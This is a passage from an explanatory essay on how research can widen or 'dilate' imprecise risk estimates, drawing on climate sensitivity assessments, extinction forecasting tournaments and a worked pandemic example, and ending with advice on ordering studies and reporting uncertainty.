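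Later research on ambiguous messages has mostly addressed other questions. In *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022) found that ambiguous language significantly affected some participants. Shishkin and Ortoleva point out that in an earlier version of that experiment, one of the three messages was informative and the design didn't allow a test of dilation.

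## Has research on real risks widened the estimates?

Research on climate change has sometimes widened published estimates, but there is no clear case of dilation in those estimates or in forecasts of human extinction. Dilation is hard to observe because it means the range would widen whatever the research found, and we see only the finding that occurred. Establishing it requires showing that the range would also have widened if the research had come out differently.

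An estimate can become less certain in other ways, such as one-outcome widening. A single probability distribution, which gives an exact probability to each possible value of a quantity, may spread out while those probabilities stay exact. Researchers may also find a possibility that their estimates had left out.

### Climate sensitivity since 1979

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5°C. *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?* (Sherwood and Forest, 2024) reports that the committee had two early climate models and tried to allow for the processes those models left out. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research,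 has since published its own ranges. In 2020 Sherwood and other scientists published an assessment that combined all the main evidence.

| Year | Assessment | Likely range (°C) | Width (°C) | Best estimate (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney committee | 1.5–4.5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 2007 | IPCC, fourth report | 2.0–4.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2013 | IPCC, fifth report | 1.5–4.5 | 3.0 | None |
| 2020 | Sherwood and others | 2.6–3.9 | 1.3 | About 3 |
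| 2021 | IPCC, sixth report | 2.5–4.0 | 1.5 | 3 |

The IPCC's range for climate sensitivity widened between 2007 and 2013 as research continued, and the IPCC stopped giving a best estimate. *The perception of climate sensitivity* (Ikefuji and Magnus, 2020) quotes its footnote explaining that different lines of evidence disagreed. Estimates based on warming since the nineteenth century tended to be lower than those based on models or on ancient climates.

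These are ranges of temperatures, not probabilities, so a wider one doesn't necessarily mean more ambiguity. But the IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66 percent, which is itself an imprecise probability. The 2007 range therefore put the probability that sensitivity was between 2 and 4.5°C at 66 percent or more. The 2013 range sets no such minimum, because it also includes values between 1.5 and 2°C. Judging by the likely ranges alone, the probability that sensitivity is between 2 and 4.5°C became more ambiguous.

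This still isn't evidence of dilation. If the historical record had agreed with the models, the IPCC would have had no obvious reason to lower the bottom of its range or withdraw its best estimate. The history therefore supports at most one-outcome widening.

Researchers can also learn a great deal over several decades without narrowing a published range, if that range was too narrow to begin with. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler, quoted in Skeptical Science's *Climate Science Glossary*, thinks the 1979 range was far too narrow for what scientists knew at the time.

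### Why one line of evidence became weaker

The range finally narrowed in 2021, but the historical record taken alone became less informative. A simple formula shows why:

climate sensitivity = (extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide) / λ

The extra heating is about 4 watts per square metre, and λ is the extra heat that the Earth sheds for each degree of warming. If the historical record implies that λ is 1.6, sensitivity is 4 / 1.6 = 2.5°C. Early studies treated λ as constant. But clouds respond to where the warming occurs as well as to how much there is, and the pattern of warming is likely to change. If λ later fell to 1, sensitivity would be 4°C, and the historical record could look the same either way. (The two values of λ are invented.)

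Climate scientists call this the pattern effect. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's sixth report, concluded that the historical record still helps to rule out low values but no longer sets an upper limit by itself, although the fifth report had said it did. This case most resembles discovering a possibility that earlier estimates had left out. Nobody had worked out beforehand how the range would change depending on whether a study found that the pattern mattered.

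The overall range narrowed anyway because other evidence improved. Forster and colleagues put the uncertainty about how clouds respond to warming at about half of what it had been in the fifth report. Researchers also gave more weight to evidence from ancient climates, which counts against very high sensitivities because they would imply more warming since the last ice age than seems to have occurred. Here, learning more about one part of the problem helped narrow the overall estimate, as the traditional view of evidence would suggest.

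By contrast, the climate models used for the 2021 report gave a wider range of values for climate sensitivity than the previous generation. Forster and colleagues explain that some of the new high values came from efforts to make clouds match satellite observations better, so a more realistic treatment of one process led to a wider spread of answers. This is not a clear case of dilation, because a collection of models can't simply be treated as a credal set. The models share errors and simplifications, and scientists don't regard each one as equally compatible with the evidence. Some of the most sensitive models fit recent warming and ancient climates poorly. It is also unclear what the spread would have been if the satellites had shown something else.

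### Do scientists read the same evidence in opposite ways?

Newer estimates of climate sensitivity still differ. Rovang's *Climate Sensitivity* compares two studies of the last ice age. Hansen and colleagues (2023) estimated 4.8 ± 1.2°C, while Cooper and colleagues (2024) corrected for the pattern effect and estimated 2.1 to 4.1°C. This looks like the kind of disagreement that produces dilation, because the two groups reached very different answers from much the same evidence.

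Dilation also requires a finding to raise the probability of the event for some people and lower it for others. Both groups would presumably have estimated a higher climate sensitivity if the ice age had been colder, and a lower one if it had been milder. They disagree about how much sensitivity a given temperature implies, but agree about the direction. Similarly, if the cooling effect of air pollution has hidden more of the warming than scientists thought, sensitivity is probably higher, whichever method they use.

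Sherwood and Forest describe another dispute, over which probabilities to start from before looking at the evidence. In the 2020 assessment, switching between two popular starting points moved an end of the range as much as leaving out a whole line of evidence. This kind of disagreement can't cause dilation if everyone agrees on what the evidence means, as the three doctors did when they tested the laboratory worker. Sherwood and Forest are more worried about assumptions that affect how the evidence bears on sensitivity. Past studies sometimes used essentially the same data but reached estimates that barely overlapped, because each relied on only one plausible set of assumptions. Sherwood and Forest think that several studies since 2020 have claimed narrower ranges for the same reason, and that the ranges from 2020 and 2021 are still about right.

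### Disconcerting learning

A single distribution can also widen after new evidence. In *Disconcerting learning on climate sensitivity and the uncertain future of uncertainty*, Hannart, Ghil and colleagues call this "disconcerting learning" and argue that it could well happen with climate sensitivity. Surprising but inconclusive evidence is the usual cause.

Suppose that sensitivity is either 3°C, with probability 0.9, or 6°C, with probability 0.1. An instrument gives a high or a low reading and is right 90 percent of the time. A high reading is equally likely to be a correct reading of 6°C (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09) or a mistaken reading of 3°C (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The probability of 6°C therefore rises to 0.5, and the observer is as unsure as possible between the two values. The next table shows how the standard deviation, a measure of a distribution's spread, changes with each additional high reading,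 assuming that the instrument's errors are independent.

| Readings so far | Probability of 6°C | Standard deviation (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| One high | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Two high | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Three high | 0.99 | 0.33 |

Uncertainty rises after a surprising finding, then falls once further evidence confirms it. *Uncertain future of climate uncertainty* (Curry, 2013) reproduces conclusions in which Hannart and colleagues describe the same pattern. They found that disconcerting learning, in which new evidence increases uncertainty, is most likely when a distribution is lopsided or gives substantial probability to extreme values.

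Estimates of climate sensitivity extend further above the central value than below it, partly because sensitivity is calculated by dividing by λ. If λ is 1.33, sensitivity is 3°C. Raising λ by 0.5 reduces sensitivity by only 0.8°C, while lowering it by 0.5 increases sensitivity by 1.8°C.

No ambiguity is involved, because the observer in the example has an exact probability at every step. Nor could the spread have grown whatever the instrument showed. A low reading would have cut the standard deviation from 0.90 to 0.33. In general, for any distribution with a finite variance (the square of the standard deviation),

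old variance = average new variance + variance of the new means

The last term can't be negative, so the average new variance is never larger than the old one. Unlike dilation, this kind of spreading can follow some findings but not all of them.

Cooke and Wielicki (2018), in *Probabilistic reasoning about measurements of equilibrium climate sensitivity*, modelled what scientists would learn about climate sensitivity from 30 years of satellite measurements of trends in global temperature and in how clouds affect the sunlight reaching the Earth. Before any measurements, the standard deviation for climate sensitivity was 1.24°C. A high reading for the cloud trend raised it to 1.34°C. A low reading for the temperature trend did not raise the standard deviation, because the starting distribution had a long tail only at the high end.

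Together, the two readings reduced the standard deviation to about 0.68°C, even though one pointed to a high sensitivity and the other to a low one. When two instruments disagree like this, their errors are probably in opposite directions, so the true value is likely to be somewhere in between. With better instruments, the same two readings would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.29°C. Averaged over all possible readings, 30 years of measurements would shrink the uncertainty to 73 percent of its starting level with existing satellites and to 32 percent with the better ones. Someone who saw only the high cloud reading might think the programme had failed, although programmes like it usually narrow the estimate.

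Hannart and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about climate sensitivity is a poor measure of scientific progress. *Quantifying How Much Has Been Learned from a Research Study* (2025) proposes a measure that counts any change of opinion as learning, whether uncertainty grows or shrinks. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the amount of probability that has to move to turn the old distribution into the new one, multiplied by how far it moves. In the invented example, a high reading moves a probability of 0.4 by 3°C, a distance of 1.2°C, while a low reading gives only about 0.26°C. By this measure, the observer learns more from the high reading, even though it leaves them less certain.

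### Becoming more certain of the wrong answer

Hannart and colleagues extended the idea of "negative learning", which Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues introduced in 2008 to describe cases where new information moves scientists' beliefs further from the truth. Cooke and Wielicki use the same term for a growth in uncertainty, which is different because scientists can become less certain while getting closer to the truth.

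Oppenheimer and colleagues simulated the second case using a standard economic model of climate change. They added a process that amplifies warming once the temperature has risen by 1°C and raises the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide by 40 percent. The simulated scientists observed the temperature from 2000 to 2040 and updated correctly by conditioning, but they didn't know about this process, so their model left it out.

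These scientists attributed the extra warming to a high climate sensitivity. When the true value was 1.5, 3 or 5°C, their estimates narrowed around a figure that was too high. But their forecasts of future warming were too low, because the missing process didn't grow the way the effect of a higher sensitivity would. The errors in their 100-year forecasts grew as they collected more data. Emissions were therefore cut too little, at an expected cost of $1.1 trillion in 1995 dollars. When the missing process reduced warming instead, the expected cost was only about $10 billion.

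Something similar happened with the ozone layer. By the early 1980s, chemists had better figures for how fast gases react, and models predicted that emissions at 1980 levels would eventually destroy only 2 to 4 percent of the ozone. The models mostly ignored reactions on the surfaces of particles, which scientists had assumed were too slow to matter. Researchers then discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, and those reactions turned out to be crucial to its formation.

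Forecasts of nuclear power were wrong too. In the mid-1970s, even the US Atomic Energy Commission's most conservative forecast of American nuclear capacity in 2000 was more than eight times the actual figure.

None of this is dilation. In the simulation, the range narrowed when it should have widened, so a rule that judged research by how much it narrowed an estimate would have rewarded the simulated scientists for their mistake.

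### Forecasts of human extinction

Forecasts of extinction are closer to the imprecise probabilities discussed so far, because people give different probabilities to the same event. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks, and the others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone, then exchanged arguments in teams over several months, with prizes for persuasive explanations.

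| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills at least 10 percent of people within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Humans become extinct, or nearly so | 1% | 6% |
| AI causes that extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Discussion barely narrowed the gap between the two groups, but it didn't dilate the estimate either, because people had only exchanged arguments and hadn't learned which of several possible findings was true.

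The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12 percent among the sceptics and 20 percent among the worried group. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither side changed its estimate much during the project. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about 1 point.

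Even that small figure rules out dilation for this question. If both answers widened the gap, the average gap afterwards would be larger than the current one, whatever the answers' weights. The expected gap is smaller, so at least one answer must narrow it.

Dilation between these two groups would be very unlikely for any question. Each group can be treated as one person who holds its median opinion. If a "yes" moves the sceptic down and the worried person up, a "no" must do the opposite, by the law of total probability. For a "no" to extend the range at both ends as well, the two would have to change places, with the sceptic rising above 20 percent and the worried person falling below 0.12 percent. The sceptic could rise that far only if they had given "no" a probability below 0.6 percent, because 0.006 × 20 percent is 0.12 percent.

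People who already agree about a risk are more susceptible to dilation, like the two analysts who read accident reports in opposite ways. Two members of the same group might give nuclear war the same chance of ending civilisation, but disagree about whether a small nuclear war would lead to a larger one or frighten governments into disarming. Comparing group medians doesn't reveal such disagreements.

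Asking people for conditional forecasts comes closer to a test. In 2024 the institute published 75 questions about AI, drawn from interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of extinction given different answers. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. But informativeness here measures how far an answer would move each forecaster's estimate. Testing for dilation would require comparing the whole group's range before and after every answer.

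In 2025 the institute checked the short-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters had underestimated it more. Neither group was clearly more accurate across all subjects. If both groups think faster progress makes AI more dangerous, this finding should move their estimates of the risk in the same direction. Such a result could widen or narrow the gap between the estimates, but it can't dilate it.

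### Possibilities that nobody had listed

The ozone hole shows why discovering a new possibility differs from conditioning. We can condition on a finding only if every function in the credal set already assigned it a probability. If nobody had thought of the finding, there is no probability to divide by. The list of possible findings was then incomplete, so it wasn't a partition, and the definition of dilation doesn't apply.

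A team could try to avoid this by adding "something else" to its list. It could then update on learning that something else had happened, but not on what it was, because the team had given no probabilities to the details. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed adding the new possibility and keeping the probabilities of the old ones in the same proportions, but this doesn't determine how much probability the new one should get.

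Suppose the dangerous outbreak has a probability of 0.15 and is equally likely to grow into a global catastrophe or not, so the probability of catastrophe is exactly 0.075. The team then realises that the pathogen could also spread to crops and cause a global famine. It puts the chance of this at between 0 and 20 percent per outbreak, and it keeps the other two outcomes equally likely. At 20 percent, those have a probability of 0.4 each, so 60 percent of outbreaks lead to a catastrophe of either kind. The total probability of catastrophe now ranges from 0.075 to 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09. The estimate has widened only because the team has changed what it is estimating and the list of outcomes it uses.

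Unawareness may also be a reason to use ranges before anyone makes such a discovery. People who try to improve the distant future can describe its outcomes only in broad terms, such as "humanity settles other planets". Each description covers many futures, some of which nobody has imagined, so any exact figure for their average value seems arbitrary. On this view, as in the poll with undecided voters, the range doesn't stand for a true figure that more thought would reveal.

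This can make options impossible to compare. Suppose a policy has an expected value between −10 and 30, and doing nothing is worth 0. Improving the policy by 1 shifts the range to between −9 and 31, so we still can't tell whether it is better than doing nothing. If the two options had been equal, the same improvement would have made the policy better.

This problem is smaller in everyday decisions. Someone eating a sandwich hasn't considered every way it could kill them, but they understand roughly how sandwiches affect them and have eaten many before. People don't have a good understanding of the processes that shape the distant future, or a record of success in dealing with it. They have also repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of whether something was beneficial.

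One objection is that superforecasters often do well on complicated political questions without listing every possible cause. A reply is that political events depend on fairly familiar human behaviour, while the distant future may depend on things unlike anything people have seen. This reply seems reasonable for the total value of the future, but less convincing for a well-defined event such as a pandemic, which has past cases to learn from.

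The right width for the range is also hard to determine, and choosing −10 and 30 may be as arbitrary as choosing a single number. Defenders of ranges accept that the ends are vague, but say that a single number is more precise than the evidence supports. In their view, if a newly discovered possibility suddenly widens an estimate, the earlier range was probably too narrow.

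## What should researchers do if they want to narrow a risk estimate?

Before researchers study one stage of a catastrophe, they should work out what each possible finding would imply for the later stages. In the two-stage example, they would see that studying next year's strain widens the estimate unless somebody also finds out how often outbreaks of each strain grow, so it is best to study growth first.

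### A check before the study begins

To start the check, the team lists possible findings, such as "laboratory strain" and "animal strain", so that exactly one will turn out true. The team asks each expert how likely an outbreak would be after each finding, and how likely that outbreak would be to grow. The second question is easy to leave out because the study isn't about growth. Multiplying an expert's two answers gives that expert's probability of a catastrophe after the finding. For each finding, the new range runs from the lowest product to the highest.

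The team also needs to keep track of which answers belong together. If it let the growth figures for the two strains vary separately, it would get the rectangular credal set, which contradicts the pooled figure and would hide that the study dilates the probability of a catastrophe (C). Iskandar (2026) similarly warns in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* that, in medical decisions, separate ranges for each treatment's benefits don't determine what perfect information would be worth, because that depends on how the benefits vary together.

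A quicker test is to ask each expert privately whether each possible finding would make the whole catastrophe more or less likely. If they all give the same answer for even one finding, dilation can't occur. If they disagree about every finding, it may occur, especially if their current estimates are close together. The question has to be about the whole catastrophe, since everyone agrees that an outbreak is more likely in a laboratory year. If an expert replies that it depends on how well laboratories contain their outbreaks, containment is what to study next.

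The team should do all this before it knows the result. Otherwise, it may choose whichever assumption about growth makes the result look most informative.

### Why the order of studies matters

We will call the study that identifies next year's strain the source study. A second study, the growth study, might find that laboratory outbreaks grow with probability b1 = 0.6 and animal outbreaks with probability b2 = 0.3. These values would fit the pooled figure, because (2/3) × 0.6 + (1/3) × 0.3 = 0.5. The probability of a catastrophe would then be 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 in a laboratory year and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 in an animal year.

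| Order of studies | C, at the start | C, after one study | C, after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, then growth | 0.075 | 0.05–0.15 or 0–0.10 | 0.12 or 0.03 |
| Growth, then source | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.12 or 0.03 |

Both orders lead to the same final estimate, but only the first order gives a wide range after one study. This matters if someone has to make a decision before the second study is finished, or if the money runs out before then.

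Together, the source study and the growth study show whether next year's risk is 0.12 or 0.03, but a funder who judged each by how much it narrowed the estimate on its own would reject both. The source study alone widens the estimate, and the growth study alone leaves C at 0.075 whatever it finds, provided that it doesn't change the pooled figure or the probability of an outbreak.

The growth study needs to cover only one strain, because the pooled figure then determines the other:

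b2 = 1.5 − 2 × b1

Studying the animal strain is better if both strains are equally easy to measure. An error of 0.05 in b2 changes the final estimate by 0.005, whichever strain is the threat, while the same error in b1 changes it by 0.01. But animal outbreaks are half as common, so researchers may have less to learn from.

The study doesn't have to give an exact figure either. Showing that b1 is above 0.375 would rule out a reversal and prevent dilation. If the study showed only that b1 was between 0.5 and 0.7, C would be 0.10–0.14 in a laboratory year and 0.01–0.05 in an animal year.

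### When is research on the link worth more?

We can compare the two studies using the earlier decision about protection, which costs 0.09 and prevents a loss of 1. The next table shows how much each study would reduce expected loss for three kinds of funder.

| How the funder decides | Source study alone | Growth study alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin rule, choosing afresh after each finding | −0.015 | 0 | 0 to 0.03 |
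| Maxmin rule, keeping to a plan made beforehand | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.03 |
| Single probabilities, with every possible b1 equally likely | 0.005 | 0 | 0.009 |

For the two funders who use the maxmin rule, the value of doing both studies depends on b1 and is 0.015 when b1 = 0.6. The growth study is worth nothing alone, but it can be worth more than the source study if someone is going to identify the strain anyway, for example through routine monitoring. The growth study would then reduce the expected loss for the funder in the first row by 0.015 to 0.045.

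When the evidence supports only a credal set, Iskandar recommends reporting a study's value under a stated decision rule, which the funder should choose before seeing the results. Iskandar also recommends reporting the range of values the study would have if the decision were based on each function in the set alone. For the source study, that range is 0 to 0.03. If the study cost 0.04, it wouldn't be worth doing under any function, while at 0.01 whether it was worth doing would depend on b1.

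Iskandar's formula for the value under a rule assumes that the funder picks the best plan in advance and keeps to it. It gives 0 for the maxmin rule, as in the second row of the table. It can't give a negative value, so it would leave out the harm to a funder who makes a new choice after the finding. Rules that may permit several options, such as maximality, don't give a single value unless the funder also decides how to pick among those options.

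Research on the link is generally most useful when the later stages could reverse the meaning of a finding and the resulting range includes a probability at which someone would act differently. If experts can already rule out a reversal, or if the first stage screens off the evidence, as with the alarm, research on the first stage can narrow the estimate by itself. Research on the link also has to be feasible. Because nobody can observe many global catastrophes, researchers may have to study smaller steps, such as how quickly people detect and contain an outbreak.

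### Is a narrow range the right goal?

One view is that a wider range is an honest result and researchers shouldn't aim for a narrow one. Often the only way to keep an estimate precise is to add an assumption. In the puzzle of the three prisoners, the prisoner who questions the guard can keep his chance of a pardon at 1/3 by assuming that the guard picks at random when free to choose. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* points out that this assumption may seem natural, but neither the story nor the guard's answer supports it. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* calls dilation "arguably acceptable" in the same puzzle because its source is easy to see.

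On this view, a funder should pay for the source study if knowing the strain would be useful apart from the risk estimate, perhaps for deciding whether to inspect laboratories or monitor animals. The funder should then publish the wider range and not treat it as a failure.

However, acting on an honestly reported range can still lead to bad decisions. Grünwald and Halpern show that when a finding widens an exact probability to 0–1, ignoring the finding works much better than acting on the wider range if the original probability was close to 0 or 1. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.01. Someone who predicts that it won't happen will be wrong once in a hundred times. If a finding widens the range to 0–1, someone who wants to do as well as possible in the worst case would predict by tossing a coin, and would be wrong half the time. Catastrophes are usually improbable, so planners face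 this danger. A funder can avoid it by publishing the wide range but keeping to a plan made before the study.

### Fragile single numbers

Gregory Lewis prefers to keep single probabilities and say how fragile they are. The EA Forum's *Credal resilience* defines resilience as how much someone expects new evidence to change a probability. Lewis argues in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that research should go to questions where the current estimate is fragile, the stakes are high and progress is possible.

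A funder who follows this advice and treats every possible b1 as equally likely would value the source study at 0.005, and should fund it if it costs less than that. If the study finds the laboratory strain, the funder would estimate C at 0.10 and expect the growth study to change that estimate by 0.025 on average, so growth may be the next thing to study.

But an estimate's resilience depends on which research someone has in mind. The starting estimate of 0.075 wouldn't move at all after the growth study alone, but would move by about 0.031 on average after both studies. A funder who checked resilience against one study at a time would therefore wrongly dismiss the growth study.

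In *Terminate deliberation based on resilience, not certainty* (2023), Lewis also uses resilience to decide when to stop deliberating. In one example, someone is 60 percent sure that they should go to medical school, and expects a year of reflection to change this by about 20 percentage points. They have roughly a 30 percent chance of changing their mind, so waiting may be worthwhile. A year later they are 58 percent sure, but expect another year to change this by only 5 points, with a 6 percent chance of changing their mind. They should now decide, even though they are slightly less sure than before. Similarly, researchers who wait for a narrow range may never get one.

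Lewis's main objection to ranges is that they can fail to narrow as evidence comes in. If someone thinks a coin's chance of landing heads could be anything between 0 and 1, the range for the next toss may still be 0 to 1 after any number of tosses. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* suggests that this failure to learn may be a bigger problem than dilation. It could affect the growth study too. Suppose 60 out of 100 simulated laboratory outbreaks grow. A function that assigned probability 1 to b1 being 0.25 before the study would still do so afterwards, although this result is nearly a trillion times less probable if b1 is 0.25 than if it is 0.6.

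Researchers therefore need a way to discard probability functions that predict the data badly, and should agree on it in advance. The compromise between conditioning and Dempster's rule would do this, although it breaks Walley's consistency requirements. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, an online discussion of how to act when long-run effects are unclear, makes a related argument that people who can tell plausible probability functions from implausible ones can probably also judge some to be more plausible than others, instead of just including or excluding each one.

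The single-number approach needs weights, which the evidence may not supply. Someone might just as reasonably treat every possible ratio of b2 to b1, from 0 to 4, as equally likely, instead of every value of b1. The average b1 is then about 0.41, so C has a probability of about 0.082 after the laboratory finding and 0.068 after the animal one. Both are below 0.09, so this person would never buy protection, and the source study would be worth nothing to them instead of 0.005. Lewis accepts that different single-number estimates can lead to different decisions, but thinks the problem is much smaller than with ranges. Funders can repeat the calculation with several sets of weights to see whether the choice of weights matters.

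### Uncertainty that research may not remove

Some philosophers think that ranges for long-run effects are so wide that most research won't help us choose between options. In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), Mogensen develops an argument that Hilary Greaves made in 2016. Mogensen compares a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The bed nets save lives, but they may also raise or lower the population, and people disagree about whether a larger population would be good in the long run. If these effects outweigh the immediate benefits, some probability functions in a reasonable credal set may favour the wish-granting charity. The maximality rule then permits donating to either charity.

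The first stage of this argument is the effect of bed nets on population, and the second is the effect of population on the future. Suppose bed nets are equally likely to raise or lower the population by the same amount. Let the value of a rise be v, which could be anywhere from −10 to 10, and the value of a fall be −v. (These numbers are invented.) The expected value of the population effect is then 0, whatever v is. If a study showed which way the population would go, the expected value would widen to a range of −10 to 10, whether the study found a rise or a fall. So a better study of bed nets and birth rates could leave a donor less able to compare the charities.

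Lewis would respond by studying v. Learning whether population growth is good in the long run may be much harder than counting the deaths that bed nets prevent, but the answer matters far more. Mogensen is less hopeful about research on the long run, because long-run effects unfold over periods too long for anyone to observe. Mogensen writes that good evidence about projects meant to improve the distant future is not "in the offing". Some people who share this view conclude that research on the easier parts of such a question is futile if the remaining parts still leave it unclear whether an option is good or bad. They suggest choosing on other grounds, such as a duty to stop serious harm that is happening now.

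The maximality rule permits a funder either to pay for the source study or to decline it. The growth study could still settle whether to buy protection if the funder cares only about next year's catastrophe. But if they care about the total long-run value of preventing a catastrophe, even an exact figure for C might not be enough to rank their options. Mogensen claims only that maximality is too plausible to rule out, and is still inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities.

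In the outbreak example, all three positions imply a probability for C of 0.12 in a laboratory year and 0.03 in an animal year once b1 and b2 are known. They lead to different advice mainly when nobody can study growth, or when the growth study still leaves a wide range.

### What to publish

Along with the final range, researchers should publish the conditional estimates and the assumptions that connect them. Readers can't tell from the range alone why it is wide or what would narrow it.

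| What to publish | Laboratory strain | Animal strain |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an outbreak | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Probability that an outbreak grows | 0.25–0.75 | 0–1 |
| Probability of a catastrophe | 0.05–0.15 | 0–0.10 |
| Catastrophe, if all animal outbreaks grow | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Catastrophe, if no animal outbreaks grow | 0.15 | 0 |

The team should also report that C had a probability of 0.075 before the study, that half of all outbreaks grow, and that they assumed no limit on how much the strains differ. A later team that measured b1 could then calculate b2 and both probabilities of a catastrophe without repeating any work. If the ranges come from a group of experts, the team should report each expert's full set of answers, because ranges for separate stages can hide disagreements about how the stages are connected.

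The last two rows of the table show which assumption gives each end of the two ranges for a catastrophe. A commenter in *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, an online discussion of decision rules, similarly asks forecasters who give a range of 10 to 40 percent to say under what conditions they would give each number.

Lewis's *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2023) advises giving an exact estimate along with how far it might move, such as a 12 percent chance of famine that five more hours of work would probably change by 6 percentage points. Rounding 12 percent to 10 would introduce an error of one-sixth into every later calculation that uses it. This is a good argument against vague phrases like "roughly 10 percent", but not against a range with clearly stated assumptions. Researchers can publish both the range and a best estimate,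 as long as they state the weights used to get the best estimate.
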